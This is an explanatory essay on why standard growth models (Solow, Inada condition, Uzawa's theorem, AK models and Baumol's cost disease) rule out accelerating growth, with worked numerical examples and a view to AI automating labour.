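# Why standard growth models rule out accelerating growth: capital accumulation, the replacement of labour and the Baumol effect

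## What accelerating growth means and what the models assume

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Economists study it with growth models, small sets of equations that relate output to a few inputs, such as machines, workers and technical knowledge. The standard models descend from work of the 1950s. In their usual form, they imply that in the long run output per person grows either at a constant percentage rate or ever more slowly. They rule out accelerating growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

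The record of the richest countries looks much the same. In the United States, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all that a country produces in a year) rose from about $3,000 per person in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, adjusted for inflation. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) puts the average growth rate at about 2% a year. The rate was 1.76% between 1870 and 1929, 2.5% between 1950 and 1973, and 1.82% between 1973 and 1995. The Great Depression cut income per person by nearly a fifth in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak. Over the whole period, income per person stayed close to the 2% trend line.

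The models may agree with the historical record because they capture something that holds growth down and will continue to do so. Or economists may have chosen equations that yield steady growth because they had observed steady growth, in which case the agreement is poor evidence about an economy whose conditions have changed. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the question practical, since machines that could do all human work would change the input that most of the models treat as scarce. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay on that possibility, starts from 150 years of stable US growth and still calls an acceleration "distinctly possible".

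### Output, inputs and incomes

A growth model starts from a production function, which gives the output an economy can make from its inputs. Economists write it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other produced equipment) and L is labour (human work). They usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020) defend this assumption in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, by imagining a second earth with the same workers and machines, which would presumably double output.

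Doubling only one input raises output by less than doubling both. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other input stays the same. Economists usually assume that it falls as the input becomes more plentiful. If the number of bakers stays the same, a bakery's tenth oven adds less bread than its second.

Marginal products also determine what workers and owners of capital earn. When many firms compete for workers, a firm that pays a worker less than the worker adds to output will lose that worker to a rival, so the wage rises to the marginal product of labour. Competition likewise sets the rent on a machine equal to the machine's marginal product. Suppose that 1,000 workers and their ovens make 100,000 loaves a day, and that one more worker would add 65 loaves. Each worker then earns 65 loaves a day, total wages are 65,000 loaves, and the labour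 share (the fraction of income that goes to workers) is 65%. The owners of the ovens receive the remaining 35%, the capital share, because under constant returns, paying labour and capital their marginal products uses up output exactly.

Technology enters the models as a multiplier on capital and labour. In the form Y = F(AK, BL), a rise in A is called capital-augmenting because it has the same effect on output as adding machines, and a rise in B is called labour-augmenting because it has the same effect as adding workers.

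Capital, unlike human labour, is an accumulable input, which means that people can make more of it out of output. Most of the later argument depends on this difference. Each year households and firms save a fraction s of output Y and invest it as new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital K depreciates (wears out or becomes obsolete). The capital stock therefore changes by sY − δK. In Jones's data the total US stock is worth about three years of GDP. If 5% of it depreciates each year (a round number for illustration), the country must save 15% of its output to keep the stock constant, and 21% to let it grow by 2%. The basic models have no such equation for labour. They take population growth as given, and more investment cannot raise it, so higher output leads to more capital but not to more people.

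### How easily capital replaces labour

How much the shortage of people matters depends on how well machines can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ), which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. A high σ means firms readily replace labour with capital.

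Trammell and Korinek illustrate the idea with food, since food and other goods are poor substitutes for each other. When food was much scarcer, it was so expensive that it took up a larger share of people's incomes. Well-fed people have little use for much more food, so as it became plentiful, its price fell steeply and its share of spending shrank. If food becomes 1% more plentiful relative to other goods, its relative price has to fall by 1/σ% before people will buy it all. With σ at 0.5, the price falls by 2%, and spending on food relative to other goods drops by about 1%. With σ at 2, the price would fall by only 0.5%, and relative spending on food would rise.

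The same arithmetic applies when capital is the input that becomes plentiful and labour the one that stays scarce:

- With σ below one, the capital share falls as capital piles up. Economists call such inputs gross complements, and the scarce one, labour, comes to limit output.
- With σ equal to one, the falling return on capital exactly offsets its growing quantity, and the shares do not move.
- With σ above one, the capital share rises. The inputs are gross substitutes, and a shortage of labour no longer sets a limit on output.

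A σ of zero means that firms use the inputs in fixed proportions, and an infinite σ means that one input can always replace the other at the same rate.

### Four growth paths

"Faster growth" can mean several things, and the models treat them differently. The table shows four imaginary economies that all begin with an output of 100 and a growth rate of 2%. Each cell gives the growth rate in that year and then output, with growth compounding continuously.

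| Path | Year 0 | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 2%; 100 | 2%; 149 | 2%; 223 | 2%; 272 |
| Single step up to 20% in year 10 | 2%; 100 | 20%; 903 | 20%; 49,300 | 20%; 364,000 |
| Type I: the rate doubles every ten years | 2%; 100 | 8%; 238 | 32%; 7,580 | 64%; 767,000 |
| Type II: the rate rises in proportion to output | 2%; 100 | 3.3%; 167 | 10%; 500 | infinite |

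The economy whose growth rate steps up to 20% becomes enormously rich, but its growth does not accelerate after the step. Trammell and Korinek cite the Industrial Revolution as an example of such a rise, from a growth rate near zero to over 2%. If an economy's growth rate climbs for some decades and then levels off, its long-run growth does not accelerate either.

The names Type I and Type II come from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. Their example is an economy in which machines perform every task, so output equals technology times capital, Y = AK. Savings fund new machines, which increase output without additional workers. If technology improves at a constant rate g, output grows at g + sA − δ, where s is the savings rate and δ is the depreciation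 rate. Because A grows exponentially, the growth rate eventually does too.

In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The simplest equation with this property is dA/dt = A^(1+m), where m is greater than zero. Setting m = 0 gives ordinary exponential growth. With any positive m, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A becomes infinite at time 1/(m·A₀^m), where A₀ is the starting level. The last row of the table shows the case m = 1. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, a pattern mathematicians call hyperbolic growth.

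The economies' ranking by output changes over time. In year 40 the Type II economy is well behind both the Type I economy and the one that stepped up to 20%, and even in year 49 its output is only 5,000. A few decades of its early data would show what looks like a mild acceleration. The types describe where growth eventually leads, not how fast it is in a given decade. Writers who predict a technological "singularity" have meant one type or the other. Aghion and colleagues think the computer scientist Vernor Vinge meant Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil meant Type I.

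Infinite output is a feature of the equations, not a forecast. Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules it out, along with endless exponential growth, even at the ordinary 2%. An economy could, however, follow one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other limit that has not mattered recently begins to constrain growth. A model may exclude acceleration altogether, delay it, or allow only a single step up.

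### The facts that growth theorists set out to match

The constant path owes its place in growth theory largely to the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor. Kaldor (1961), in *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, argued that a theorist ought to begin with a summary of the facts that a model has to explain. Statistics being full of snags, he wanted the summary to be "stylized", keeping to broad tendencies and leaving out detail. Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, list his six facts as follows:

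1. Output per worker grows at a sustained rate.
2. So does capital per worker.
3. The return on capital is stable.
4. The ratio of capital to output is stable.
5. Capital and labour receive stable shares of national income.
6. Fast-growing countries differ appreciably in how fast they grow.

The Federal Reserve publishes a version of the list that goes back to a 1957 article by Kaldor and has rising real wages in place of the sixth fact.

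Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, describe steady growth and steady factor shares as cornerstones of growth theory. The shares have been a little less steady recently. In Jones's figures, the US capital share averaged 34.2% from 1948 to 2000 and had reached 38.7% by 2012.

Together, the two facts greatly narrow the choice of equations. Capital per worker has risen throughout, so if nothing else had changed, the capital share should have fallen with σ below one and risen with σ above one. To keep the share constant, a model needs either a σ of exactly one or labour-augmenting technology that raises workers' productivity as fast as capital per worker grows.

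Growth theorists openly design their models to fit steady growth. Jones writes that all modern theories of growth are "designed with this fact in mind", meaning the steady 2%. Joseph Zeira's early model of automation predicts that growth and the capital share both rise as machines take over tasks. Aghion and colleagues treat the model's conflict with Kaldor's facts as a reason to amend it. In discussing research, they call an elasticity below one "the natural case", in part because a value above one would let capital accumulation alone produce explosive growth.

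Growth did not explode during a long period of mechanisation, so it is reasonable to infer that an assumption under which it should have exploded is probably wrong for that period. But this inference is not independent evidence that growth will stay steady, because it takes steady growth as a premise. Robert Skidelsky, the biographer of Keynes, defends Kaldor's method but concedes in *Stylised Facts* (2017) that commitment to one set of facts makes breaks in trend very hard to detect. Kaldor's facts also cover a short stretch of history, whereas Jones and Romer's updated list includes accelerating growth over thousands of years.

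So the models' fit with the record of 2% growth is only weak evidence against a future acceleration. The models are more useful for identifying which assumption keeps growth steady, so that economists can check it against other evidence. For example, Trammell and Korinek rely on a separate statistical literature when they put the current elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) at one or lower.

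### Where a model can restrict growth

The restriction can lie in the production of goods, where labour is scarce. If σ is at or below one, extra machines without extra workers add less and less output. If σ is above one, capital can sustain growth by itself. Growth then rises to a higher constant rate if saving is high enough and the machines do not improve, and follows a Type I path if they keep improving.

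Automating research could also accelerate growth. Steady 2% growth requires technology to keep improving, and in most models the improvements come from people, whose number is limited and who may find new ideas increasingly hard to discover. If machines did the research, better technology would raise output, the extra output would pay for more machines, and those machines would do more research. Aghion and colleagues show that this loop can lead to a Type II explosion when machines do all of the research, provided that new ideas do not become too hard to find. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, automating research while people still make the goods may or may not speed up growth.

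Finally, the restriction can come from how tasks combine. The elasticity of substitution between tasks differs from the one between capital and labour. When it is below one, fast progress at some tasks does not make up for slow progress at others, and the slowest tasks come to limit overall growth. This is the idea behind the Baumol effect and what Charles Jones calls weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of a desktop computer, which today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s but does not make its owner anywhere near 100 million times as productive. In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that, at the level of single tasks, the productivity of capital in key US sectors has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, which would usually make the human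 tasks the slow ones. But tasks done by machines can also be the slow ones. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest gains and face a physical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. If energy is essential, that limit could constrain growth even if machines did all the work.

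## 1956 to 1990: why adding capital does not sustain growth

The leading growth model of the early 1950s, named after the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, did not allow for machines replacing workers. It assumed that firms combine capital and labour in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs one driver for each lorry. Saving determined how fast the number of lorries grew, population growth determined how fast the number of drivers grew, and no mechanism in the model made the two rates converge. Unemployment therefore kept rising if the number of drivers grew faster, while more and more lorries stood idle if the number of lorries did.

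Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, traced this "knife-edge" to the assumption that capital and labour are used in fixed proportions. When he let firms vary the ratio and kept the other assumptions, the economy could adjust to any rate of population growth. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published essentially the same model that year, as Solow reminded an audience fifty years later (Dimand and Spencer, 2009, *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*).

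Economists now associate the model with a different result, that saving and investment alone cannot keep output per person growing. That result depends on a further assumption about how much one more machine adds to output when machines are already very plentiful.

### Solow's model step by step

In the textbook version of the model, the capital stock changes each year by saving minus depreciation, sY − δK. (Solow himself measured output after the replacement of worn-out capital.)

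Take an economy with a constant labour force, in which output equals the square root of capital. Households save 20% of output, and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year.

| Capital | Output | Saving | Depreciation | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |

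Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and so less saving, but it wears out just as fast. Depreciation therefore catches up with saving. When capital reaches 16 units, all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Economists call this the steady state. An economy that began with more than 16 units would save too little to maintain them, and its capital would shrink to 16.

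If households save 30% instead, the steady state moves to a capital stock of 36 and an output of 6. The country grows faster for some years and ends up 50% richer, but growth still stops. In this model, the saving rate affects the long-run level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

Population growth does not sustain growth in output per person either. If the labour force grows by 1% a year, capital and output eventually grow by 1% a year too, so output per person stays constant. It is also lower than with a constant labour force (3.3 instead of 4 with saving at 20%), because part of each year's saving goes to equip the new workers. Output per person keeps rising only if technology keeps improving, and Solow treated the rate of improvement as given from outside the model.

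### The Inada condition

The square root in this example already contains the answer. Solow drew other curves as well, including one for an economy so productive and so thrifty that capital per worker and income per head rise "beyond all limits". Textbooks exclude that curve with a condition named after Ken-Ichi Inada, who set it out in 1963. As capital per worker grows without limit, the marginal product of capital must fall to zero. (The full set of Inada conditions has four parts, two for capital and two for labour.)

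Once the condition holds, no saving rate can sustain growth. At some point another machine adds less output than it takes to replace the machine's own wear, and from then on even an economy that saved its entire output would eventually stop accumulating. The condition is in fact stronger than necessary. Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, note that growth already becomes impossible if the marginal product ends up below the depreciation rate. (This is Larry Jones, not the Charles Jones of the work on weak links.)

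Irmen and Maußner (2014), in *Essential Inputs and Unbounded Output*, report that the main justification for Inada's condition in the literature is analytical convenience, and that Inada offered no economic reason for it. They give one, based on the assumption that labour is essential, meaning that machines without workers produce nothing. If workers are removed one by one from a fixed stock of machines, output falls towards zero, and so does output per machine. Under constant returns, output per machine depends only on the ratio of machines to workers, so it must also fall towards zero if the number of workers stays the same and the machines multiply. The marginal product of capital is always below output per machine, since workers receive part of the output, so it falls to zero as well. Irmen and Maußner conclude that with essential labour the standard model is "a theory of eventual stagnation".

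Conversely, under constant returns, capital's marginal product eventually falls to exactly what a unit of capital could produce without workers. Imposing the Inada condition therefore means assuming that machines alone produce nothing.

The Inada condition was a sensible description of the machines of 1956, but it is still an assumption. It is hard to check because it concerns an economy with unlimited capital per worker, and every economy on record has had a limited amount. Solow opened his article by warning that "crucial" assumptions, those to which a theory's conclusions are highly sensitive, should be reasonably realistic. He was referring to the assumption of fixed proportions, but his warning applies equally to the Inada condition.

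### Three degrees of substitution

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) determines whether the condition holds. A convenient way to see this is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which keeps σ the same however much capital the economy has. With equal weights on the two inputs it reads

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With labour held at 1, the formula becomes Y = 2K/(K + 1) when σ = 0.5 and Y = ¼(√K + 1)² when σ = 2. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, because the exponent 1/ρ involves dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches Y = √K, the case in the example above. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, the most common one in growth theory.

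| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with capital of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with capital of 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| Output with capital of 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Output with unlimited capital | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Marginal product of capital at 100 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Limit of the marginal product | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Capital share with capital of 100 | 1% | 50% | 91% |

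When capital is a poor substitute for labour (σ = 0.5), the number of workers limits output to a ceiling of 2, however much capital is added. The first ten units of capital bring output most of the way to that ceiling, and the next ninety add very little.

At σ = 1, output has no upper limit, but each tenfold increase in capital multiplies output by only 3.16. Growth fades because each equal percentage gain in output requires a larger addition of capital than the last. With depreciation, growth stops, as in the earlier table.

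With easy substitution (σ = 2), output per unit of capital falls from 1 to 0.43 and then to 0.30, but it levels off at 0.25. Without any workers, the formula gives Y = 0.25K, so each machine can produce 0.25 by itself. Labour is therefore no longer essential, and the Inada condition fails.

### The saving threshold

Growth can last only if this remaining productivity is enough to replace old machines and add new ones. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. When capital is very plentiful, Y/K is close to 0.25, so the rate approaches 0.25s − δ. For growth to continue, the saving rate times this limit of Y/K must exceed the depreciation rate.

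With 5% depreciation, the threshold saving rate is exactly 20%. The next table compares saving rates of 20% and 30%, again holding the labour force and technology fixed.

| | Saving 20% | Saving 30% |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | Growth stops at an output of 1.75 | Growth stops at an output of 1.83 |
| σ = 1 | Growth stops at an output of 4 | Growth stops at an output of 6 |
| σ = 2 | Output has no ceiling, but its growth rate falls to zero | The growth rate falls to 2.5% a year and stays there |

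An economy with σ = 2 that saves only 15% comes to a halt like the others, at an output of about 14.

Solow worked out this case himself in the article that introduced the model, where one of his three examples has a σ of 2. He showed that, with a growing labour force, adding machines can sustain growth for ever if the saving rate times capital's limiting productivity exceeds the growth rate of labour. Such an economy, he wrote, "saves-invests enough at full employment to expand very rapidly".

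A σ above one is necessary for this result but not sufficient. At σ = 1.5 the limit of output per unit of capital is 0.125, so saving 30% of output adds only 3.75% to the capital stock each year, too little to replace the 5% that wears out. Chirinko and Mallick (2014), in *The Substitution Elasticity, Factor Shares, Long-Run Growth, and the Low-Frequency Panel Model*, use the name "Solow Interval" for the range of σ in which an economy settles down to a steady state. The interval runs from below one to somewhat above one. Above it, growth is perpetual. Below it, capital per worker declines for ever, because even when machines are very scarce, each produces too little for saving to replace those that wear out. The ends of the interval depend on saving, depreciation and the weight of capital in the production function, so knowing σ alone is not enough to tell whether accumulation could sustain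 growth. Chirinko and Mallick's own estimate of σ for US industries is about 0.4.

### Constant growth is not acceleration

When σ = 2, growth slows as capital accumulates. In the economy that saves 30%, output grows by 12.5% a year when the capital stock is 1, 6.1% when it is 10, 3.7% at 100 and 2.6% at 10,000. The rate approaches 2.5% from above. Easy substitution keeps growth from falling below that rate, but with fixed technology nothing makes it speed up.

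Recent work on AI studies what would happen if machines became much better substitutes for workers. With fixed technology, the lasting effect would therefore be a one-time increase in output.

Acceleration requires more than adding capital. One possibility is that the machines keep improving. Suppose that capital-augmenting technology doubles the effective capital in each machine. In the economy that saves 30%, saving then adds 15% to the capital stock each year while depreciation still removes 5%, so the stock's limiting growth rate rises from 2.5% to 10%. A second doubling raises it to 25%. If the improvement never ends, growth follows a Type I path. The other possibility is that output feeds back into technology, for example through research, but Solow's model leaves out this feedback.

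### Uzawa's theorem

With σ at or below one, output per person can keep growing only if technology improves, and it matters which input the improvement augments. Hirofumi Uzawa proved the central theorem on this in 1961, but Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, were surprised to find no clear statement of it in his article and provided one. Suppose that output per worker grows for ever at a constant rate g, that capital also grows at a constant rate, and that capital and labour each receive a constant, positive share of income. Then production along that path can be written as Y = F(K, BL), with B growing at rate g, which means that technology must be labour-augmenting.

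The reason is that output growth adds to capital but not to the number of workers. Firms build capital out of output, so if output grows steadily at 2% a year and a constant share goes to investment, capital eventually grows at 2% too. Under constant returns, output rises by exactly 2% when both inputs rise by 2%. If the number of workers is constant, technology therefore has to make the same workers count for 2% more each year.

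When σ = 0.5, capital-augmenting progress leads to the same ceiling of 2 as accumulation does, because better machines have the same effect as more machines. Labour-augmenting progress raises the ceiling to 2B, where each worker counts as B workers. Suppose B grows by 2% a year and households save 20%. Capital then settles at about 4.7 times the effective labour force and output at about 1.65 times, and both grow by 2% a year from then on. The capital share stays constant because capital and effective labour grow at the same rate.

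With a Cobb-Douglas function such as √(AK × L), output is the same whether A multiplies the capital or the labour, so any steady improvement counts as labour-augmenting and the theorem still holds.

The theorem assumes steady growth and derives the kind of technology it requires, so it does not show that growth will be steady. If inventors improved machines instead of making labour more productive, the capital share would change over time, and so would the growth rate. Growth would slow towards the limit set by labour if σ were below one, and would eventually accelerate if σ were above one and saving were sufficient. Jones and Scrimgeour point out that attempts in the 1960s to explain why progress should be purely labour-augmenting reached no clear answer.

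Casey and Horii (2022), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem and Capital-Augmenting Technological Change*, observe that the price of US investment goods, especially equipment, has fallen for decades relative to the price of consumer goods. Forgoing a given amount of consumption therefore yields a much larger quantity of effective capital than it once did, which amounts to capital-augmenting progress. Most estimates of σ are below one, so the Cobb-Douglas exception does not apply. The standard two-input model cannot reconcile these findings with steady growth.

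Casey and Horii's solution is to add another input that people cannot accumulate, such as land or energy. If the elasticity between capital and this input is one, improvements in machines can act like improvements in land, much as A could move from capital to labour in the Cobb-Douglas case. Growth can then be steady even though machines keep getting better and σ is below one. Irmen (2016), in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem*, goes further and regards the finding that progress must be purely labour-augmenting as mainly an artifact of the models. Both papers weaken the case for labour-augmenting technology as a description of real progress. Neither model makes growth accelerate, though, and in Casey and Horii's version a scarce input still holds the growth rate steady.

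### Models without the restriction

Some economists deliberately gave up the Inada condition. John Pitchford's 1960 article, reprinted in Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004), *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*, replaced the Cobb-Douglas function in Swan's model with the CES function. Swan had concluded that a higher saving rate eventually stops affecting growth, because output per unit of capital falls until this offsets the extra saving. Pitchford showed that when σ is above one, this ratio cannot fall below a certain floor. If saving is high enough for the economy to approach the floor, more saving permanently raises growth. He also proved that the final growth rate is the lowest the economy ever has, as in the example above, where growth slows from 12.5% to 2.5%.

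Pitchford had two practical doubts. Such an economy would take a very long time to get near its final growth rate, and he expected firms to become less willing to invest as the return on capital fell. His model could not address the second doubt because it assumed a constant saving rate.

Thirty years later, Jones and Manuelli let households decide how much to save. They wanted to explain why some countries grow quickly for decades and others do not. The standard model attributed all lasting growth in income per head to technology from outside the model, and did not explain these differences. They kept constant returns and a fixed supply of labour, and dropped only the assumption that capital's marginal product falls to zero.

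In their model, households keep saving as long as the return on capital, after depreciation, exceeds the rate at which they discount future consumption. Suppose that rate is 3% a year, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the marginal product of capital falls towards 10% but never below it. The net return then stays above 5%, which exceeds the 3% discount rate, so consumption grows without end. With logarithmic utility, a common form of preferences, its growth rate declines towards 1.05/1.03 − 1, or about 1.9% a year. If the marginal product eventually fell to 8% or less, growth would die out.

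This gives government policy a much larger role than in Solow's model, where saving affects only the level of income in the long run. A tax that took a fifth of the net return would reduce it from 5% to 4% and cut long-run growth roughly in half, to about 1%.

The result also depends on who does the saving. Jones and Manuelli's households in effect live for ever. The two economists' later article, *Finite lifetimes and growth*, replaces them with overlapping generations, in which the young have to buy the capital stock out of their own incomes. In the one-sector model with constant or diminishing returns, long-run growth then falls to zero, because the young earn too little. The σ = 2 economy shows how this can happen. When its capital rises from 100 to 10,000, total wages rise from 2.75 to about 25, but they fall from 2.75% of the value of the capital stock to 0.25%. Redistributing income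 to the young can restore growth, even if the government pays for it with income taxes. A marginal product with a high floor therefore makes perpetual growth technically possible, but whether it happens depends on who receives the income from capital.

The simplest model of this family, the AK model, is the machines-only economy Y = AK used earlier as the example of Type I growth, but with A held constant. Output then grows at the constant rate sA − δ from the start. Economists often associate the model with Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990). As Jones and Manuelli describe Rebelo's approach, it requires only that labour and other fixed inputs play no part in producing investment goods. Labour can still be essential for making consumer goods.

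FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a post by a US think tank, objects that the AK model also depends on a knife-edge condition. If output is AK^α, growth fades out when α is slightly below one, and output becomes infinite at a finite date when α is slightly above one. The objection is correct about the very long run, but the departure from steady growth can be slow. For example, with A = 0.25, a saving rate of 30%, depreciation of 5% and an initial capital stock of 1, capital initially grows by 2.5% a year. With α = 0.95, growth continues until the capital stock has multiplied more than 3,000 times. With α = 1.05, the model produces a Type II explosion after about 440 years.

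Jones and Manuelli's version relies on less restrictive assumptions than the pure AK model. Labour can contribute to output, and the returns to capital can diminish for a long time, as long as the marginal product of capital stops falling at a high enough level. Many production functions meet that requirement, including every CES function with a sufficiently high σ. But under constant returns to scale, that level depends on what machines can produce without people, and in 1990 there was little reason to think that this was more than a small amount.

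## 1967 to 2008: Baumol's argument about slow-growing sectors

The models of the 1950s treat the economy as if it made a single product, but machines have replaced labour much faster in some trades than in others. In the 1960s the Princeton economist William Baumol argued that this unevenness can slow growth by itself. He had studied the finances of the performing arts and wanted to explain why theatres, universities and American city governments kept needing more money, however well they were run.

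Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, sorted economic activities by the role of labour in them. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the work is a large part of what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour each, and critics and audiences would object to a faster version. Baumol called activities like manufacturing progressive and expected their productivity to keep growing. In the others, which he later called stagnant, he expected only sporadic gains. He accepted that the difference was one of degree, since the jet aeroplane had raised the productivity of a New York professor who lectures in California.

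### Two sectors and one wage

Labour is the only input in Baumol's model. Output in the two sectors is

stagnant output = a × L₁

progressive output = b × L₂ × e^(rt)

where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers, a and b are constants, t is the time in years and r is the rate at which productivity grows in the progressive sector. Workers can change jobs, so wages in one sector cannot fall far behind wages in the other for long, and Baumol sets them equal. He also assumes that wages rise at the rate r, which affects the general price level but not relative prices.

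The cost of one unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker. In the progressive sector both rise at the rate r, so the unit cost stays constant. In the stagnant sector the wage rises at the same rate but output per worker stays constant, so the unit cost rises at the rate r forever. Economists call this the cost disease. A music lesson becomes more expensive relative to a radio because radio factories improve, even if music teachers work as well as before.

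The outcome depends on how customers divide their spending between the two products. If the proportions never change, the division of the workforce also stays constant, and stagnant output shrinks towards zero relative to progressive output. Baumol wrote that such products tend to decline and perhaps vanish, but in this case his equations imply only a relative decline, because the same number of workers keeps making the same amount. He thought that fine hand-made pottery and the upkeep of stately homes had already declined much further than this.

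The slowdown in growth arises when people insist on having the two products in a fixed ratio, perhaps because the government subsidises the expensive one or because demand for it hardly responds to price. Each progressive worker makes more every year, so the progressive sector needs an ever smaller part of the workforce to keep its output in step. If q is the initial ratio of stagnant to progressive workers, the progressive sector's share of the workforce at time t is 1/(1 + q × e^(rt)), which tends to zero. With a constant labour force, both outputs grow at the rate

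r/(1 + q × e^(rt)),

which is r multiplied by that shrinking share. Growth therefore fades to zero, although productivity in the progressive sector never stops growing at the rate r.

### An example with lessons and radios

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Each can either give one lesson a day or make radios, starting at one a day. Productivity in radio-making grows by 5% a year, compounding continuously, and people want equal numbers of lessons and radios.

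| | Year 0 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers giving lessons | 50 | 78 | 92 | 99 |
| Workers making radios | 50 | 22 | 8 | 1 |
| Daily output of each product | 50 | 78 | 92 | 99 |
| Price of a lesson, in radios | 1 | 3.5 | 12 | 148 |
| Growth rate of output | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

After 50 years, a radio worker makes 12 times as many radios as at the start, but the economy produces only 85% more of each product. Output can never grow to more than twice its starting level, because 100 workers cannot give more than 100 lessons.

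Faster technical progress does not raise this ceiling. If productivity in radio-making grew by 10% a year, the economy would grow by 5% a year at first, but by only 0.07% a year after 50 years. If radios required no labour, everyone could move to teaching and output would double, but only once. In this economy, an acceleration in the progressive sector alone cannot produce a lasting acceleration of total output.

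The ceiling depends on the assumption that teachers never become more productive. If their productivity grew by 1% a year, the growth rate of total output would fall towards 1% instead of zero.

### When the products can replace each other

People rarely insist on exactly fixed proportions. The next table shows the same economy in year 50 for four values of the elasticity of substitution between lessons and radios. Buyers have CES preferences, which have the same form as the CES production function, and initially spend half their income on each product. The growth rate of total output is the average of the two products' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

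| Elasticity of substitution between the products | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers giving lessons | 92 | 78 | 50 | 8 |
| Lessons a day | 92 | 78 | 50 | 8 |
| Radios a day | 92 | 271 | 609 | 1,126 |
| Growth rate in year 50 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Growth rate in the very long run | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% |

With an elasticity of 2, the result is the opposite of Baumol's. Lessons become expensive, people buy radios instead, and 92% of the workforce ends up in the progressive sector. The growth rate rises from 2.5% towards 5%, the rate of progress in radio-making, and then levels off. So even when the products are gross substitutes, constant progress in one sector only raises growth to a higher constant rate. Growth would keep accelerating only if progress in that sector accelerated too.

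Baumol's conclusion about the very long run holds whenever the products are gross complements, with an elasticity below one, because growth then always fades in the end. But the ceiling may be very high if the elasticity is only slightly below one. People can become at most four times as rich as they were at the start with an elasticity of 0.5, and at most 1,024 times as rich with an elasticity of 0.9.

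### The evidence from American industries

William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on US industry data for 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). Prices rose significantly faster in industries with slower productivity growth, as the cost disease implies. The real output of these industries also fell relative to that of other industries, so the data did not fit Baumol's extreme case, in which the proportions of real output stay fixed. However, a fall in relative output is compatible with any elasticity of substitution above zero, including values at which growth eventually fades.

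Nordhaus put the loss of annual productivity growth at between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points, depending on the method. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, made a similar calculation for 63 industries between 1949 and 2019. They kept each industry's actual productivity growth but held its share of the economy at the average for 1948 to 1952, then compared the resulting overall productivity growth with the actual figure.

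Without the shift between industries, output per unit of labour would have grown by 1.67% a year instead of 1.51%, a difference of 0.16 percentage points. For total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, the difference was 0.24 points. These estimates are lower than Nordhaus's partly because they include more recent decades, when the effect was weaker, and partly because they adjust labour for workers' skills. The reduction in total factor productivity growth peaked at 0.48 points a year between 1979 and 1989 and fell to 0.13 points between 2009 and 2019.

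The Baumol effect is visible in the US record, but over seventy years it reduced growth in labour productivity by only about a tenth. The reduction was small partly because productivity also grew in most of the slower industries, if only a little.

### Slow sectors that sell to other firms

Baumol's two sectors both sell to consumers. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, a Bank of England paper published in an academic journal in 2001, showed that when the slow sector sells to other firms, moving labour into it can raise overall productivity growth. This matters because finance and business services, which sell much of their output to firms, were among the fastest-growing parts of rich economies. In the United States, Britain and France, their share of hours worked rose from around 3–4% in 1950 to about 13% by 1996.

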